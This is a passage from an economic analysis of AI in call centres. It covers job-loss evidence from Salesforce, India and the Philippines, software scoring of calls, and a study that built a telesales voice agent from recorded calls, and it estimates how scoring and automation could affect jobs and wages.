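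The American evidence in Rogelberg's article comes from one company, Salesforce, whose chief executive said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer-service roles. That figure doesn't show what happened to call-centre employment across the country, or how many of the people in those roles moved to other jobs.

Slok points to a fall in India's unemployment rate from around 7% in 2021 to 6% in July 2026. The national rate is weak evidence about call centres, which employ a tiny share of India's workforce and could shrink badly while other industries grew. The pandemic also affected the 2021 figure.

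The Philippine outsourcing workforce has grown recently, but Rest of World cites industry estimates that AI could put 300,000 people there out of work within five years and create 100,000 jobs in areas such as data curation. The net loss of 200,000 would be about 11% of the outsourcing workforce, or roughly two years of its recent growth.

### More calls for the same base pay

Renzo Bahala, a trainee at the outsourcing company Concentrix in the Philippines, told Rest of World that at his previous employer he took at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift, and people checked calls at random. At Concentrix, he takes 30 before lunch, and software scores every call. He got a small pay rise when he moved. His base pay doesn't depend on the scores, but he can lose his incentives or his job if he repeatedly scores low.

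More effort for slightly higher pay looks like the middle row of Skott and Guy's simulations. Paul Quintos, a political economist at the University of the Philippines, told the outlet that AI raises productivity with little or no improvement in wages. But Bahala has an AI assistant that finds customer information for him, so not all the extra calls come from working harder. He also changed employers, and the calls may simply be shorter.

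His account also hints at what could happen to the people who used to check calls. Suppose a centre with 1,000 workers evaluates two calls per worker each week, and each evaluation takes 15 minutes. That takes 500 hours a week, or about 13 full-time evaluators. If software takes over and workers can appeal three calls a month, as in the earlier example, reviewing the appeals takes two to three people. The centre loses about ten QA jobs, or 1% of its staff. At a lender like Omega, where each manager assessed the calls of about 22 workers, the same change could affect over 4% of staff.

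These figures are calculations rather than counts of lost jobs. An employer may also move evaluators into coaching or ask them to check the software. For most call-centre workers, software that takes the calls is a greater threat to employment than software that grades them.

### From recordings to AI agents

Scores can help an employer build that software by identifying the calls worth copying. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software company Amity did this. The team sorted about 1,000 recorded calls by whether the worker was a top or an average performer. They studied about 40 of the best calls in depth to write a job description, then examined around 40 calls for each topic to collect product details, common objections and ways of persuading people. They put all this into written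 instructions for a Google voice model.

Seven evaluators then scored calls by the AI agent and by human workers on 22 criteria, without knowing which was which. An actor played the customer in three scenarios, from cooperative to annoyed. The AI agent did about as well as people at introducing itself and explaining the product, but worse at handling objections and pushing for a sale. After the team revised the instructions and trained the model on a few dozen more examples, its scores for those two skills rose by roughly 20%, though it was still slightly behind people in the hardest scenario.

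The test was small, and nobody bought anything. The company also stood to gain from a good result. But the underlying model dates from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

If 40 good calls are enough to draft the job description, a company with hundreds of good workers could easily leave out any worker who asked to be paid for their recordings. Workers would have more leverage if a union negotiated for all of them. The union could, for example, demand a payment or a guarantee of retraining in return for letting the company use recordings to build AI agents.

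### Telling scoring and replacement apart

Suppose a centre needs 1,000 workers to handle its calls. Scoring them may change how much each one earns, but the centre still needs 1,000 unless scoring makes them faster. A software assistant that raises each worker's output by 15% cuts the requirement to about 870. AI agents that take 40% of the calls cut it to 600, and total demand would then have to rise by two-thirds to bring it back to 1,000. In practice, the centre would need somewhat more than 600 because the remaining calls would be harder and longer.

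Replacing workers with AI can also lower the pay of those who keep their jobs. If an AI agent can handle a call for £2 and a worker handles six calls an hour equally well, the employer has little reason to pay the worker more than £12 an hour. When many call centres cut jobs, workers also fear dismissal more because there are fewer other jobs to move to. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's formula, the value of being unemployed (V) falls, and the wage falls with it even if employers don't monitor more closely.

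A drop in pay after a company installs speech analytics could come from the scores, from AI agents it bought in the same year, or from job losses at other companies. Payroll records could help separate these causes. Researchers would need centres that introduced scoring at different dates but hadn't yet automated any calls. They would also have to follow workers after they left, because dismissing the lowest-paid staff raises a centre's average pay even if nobody gets a rise.
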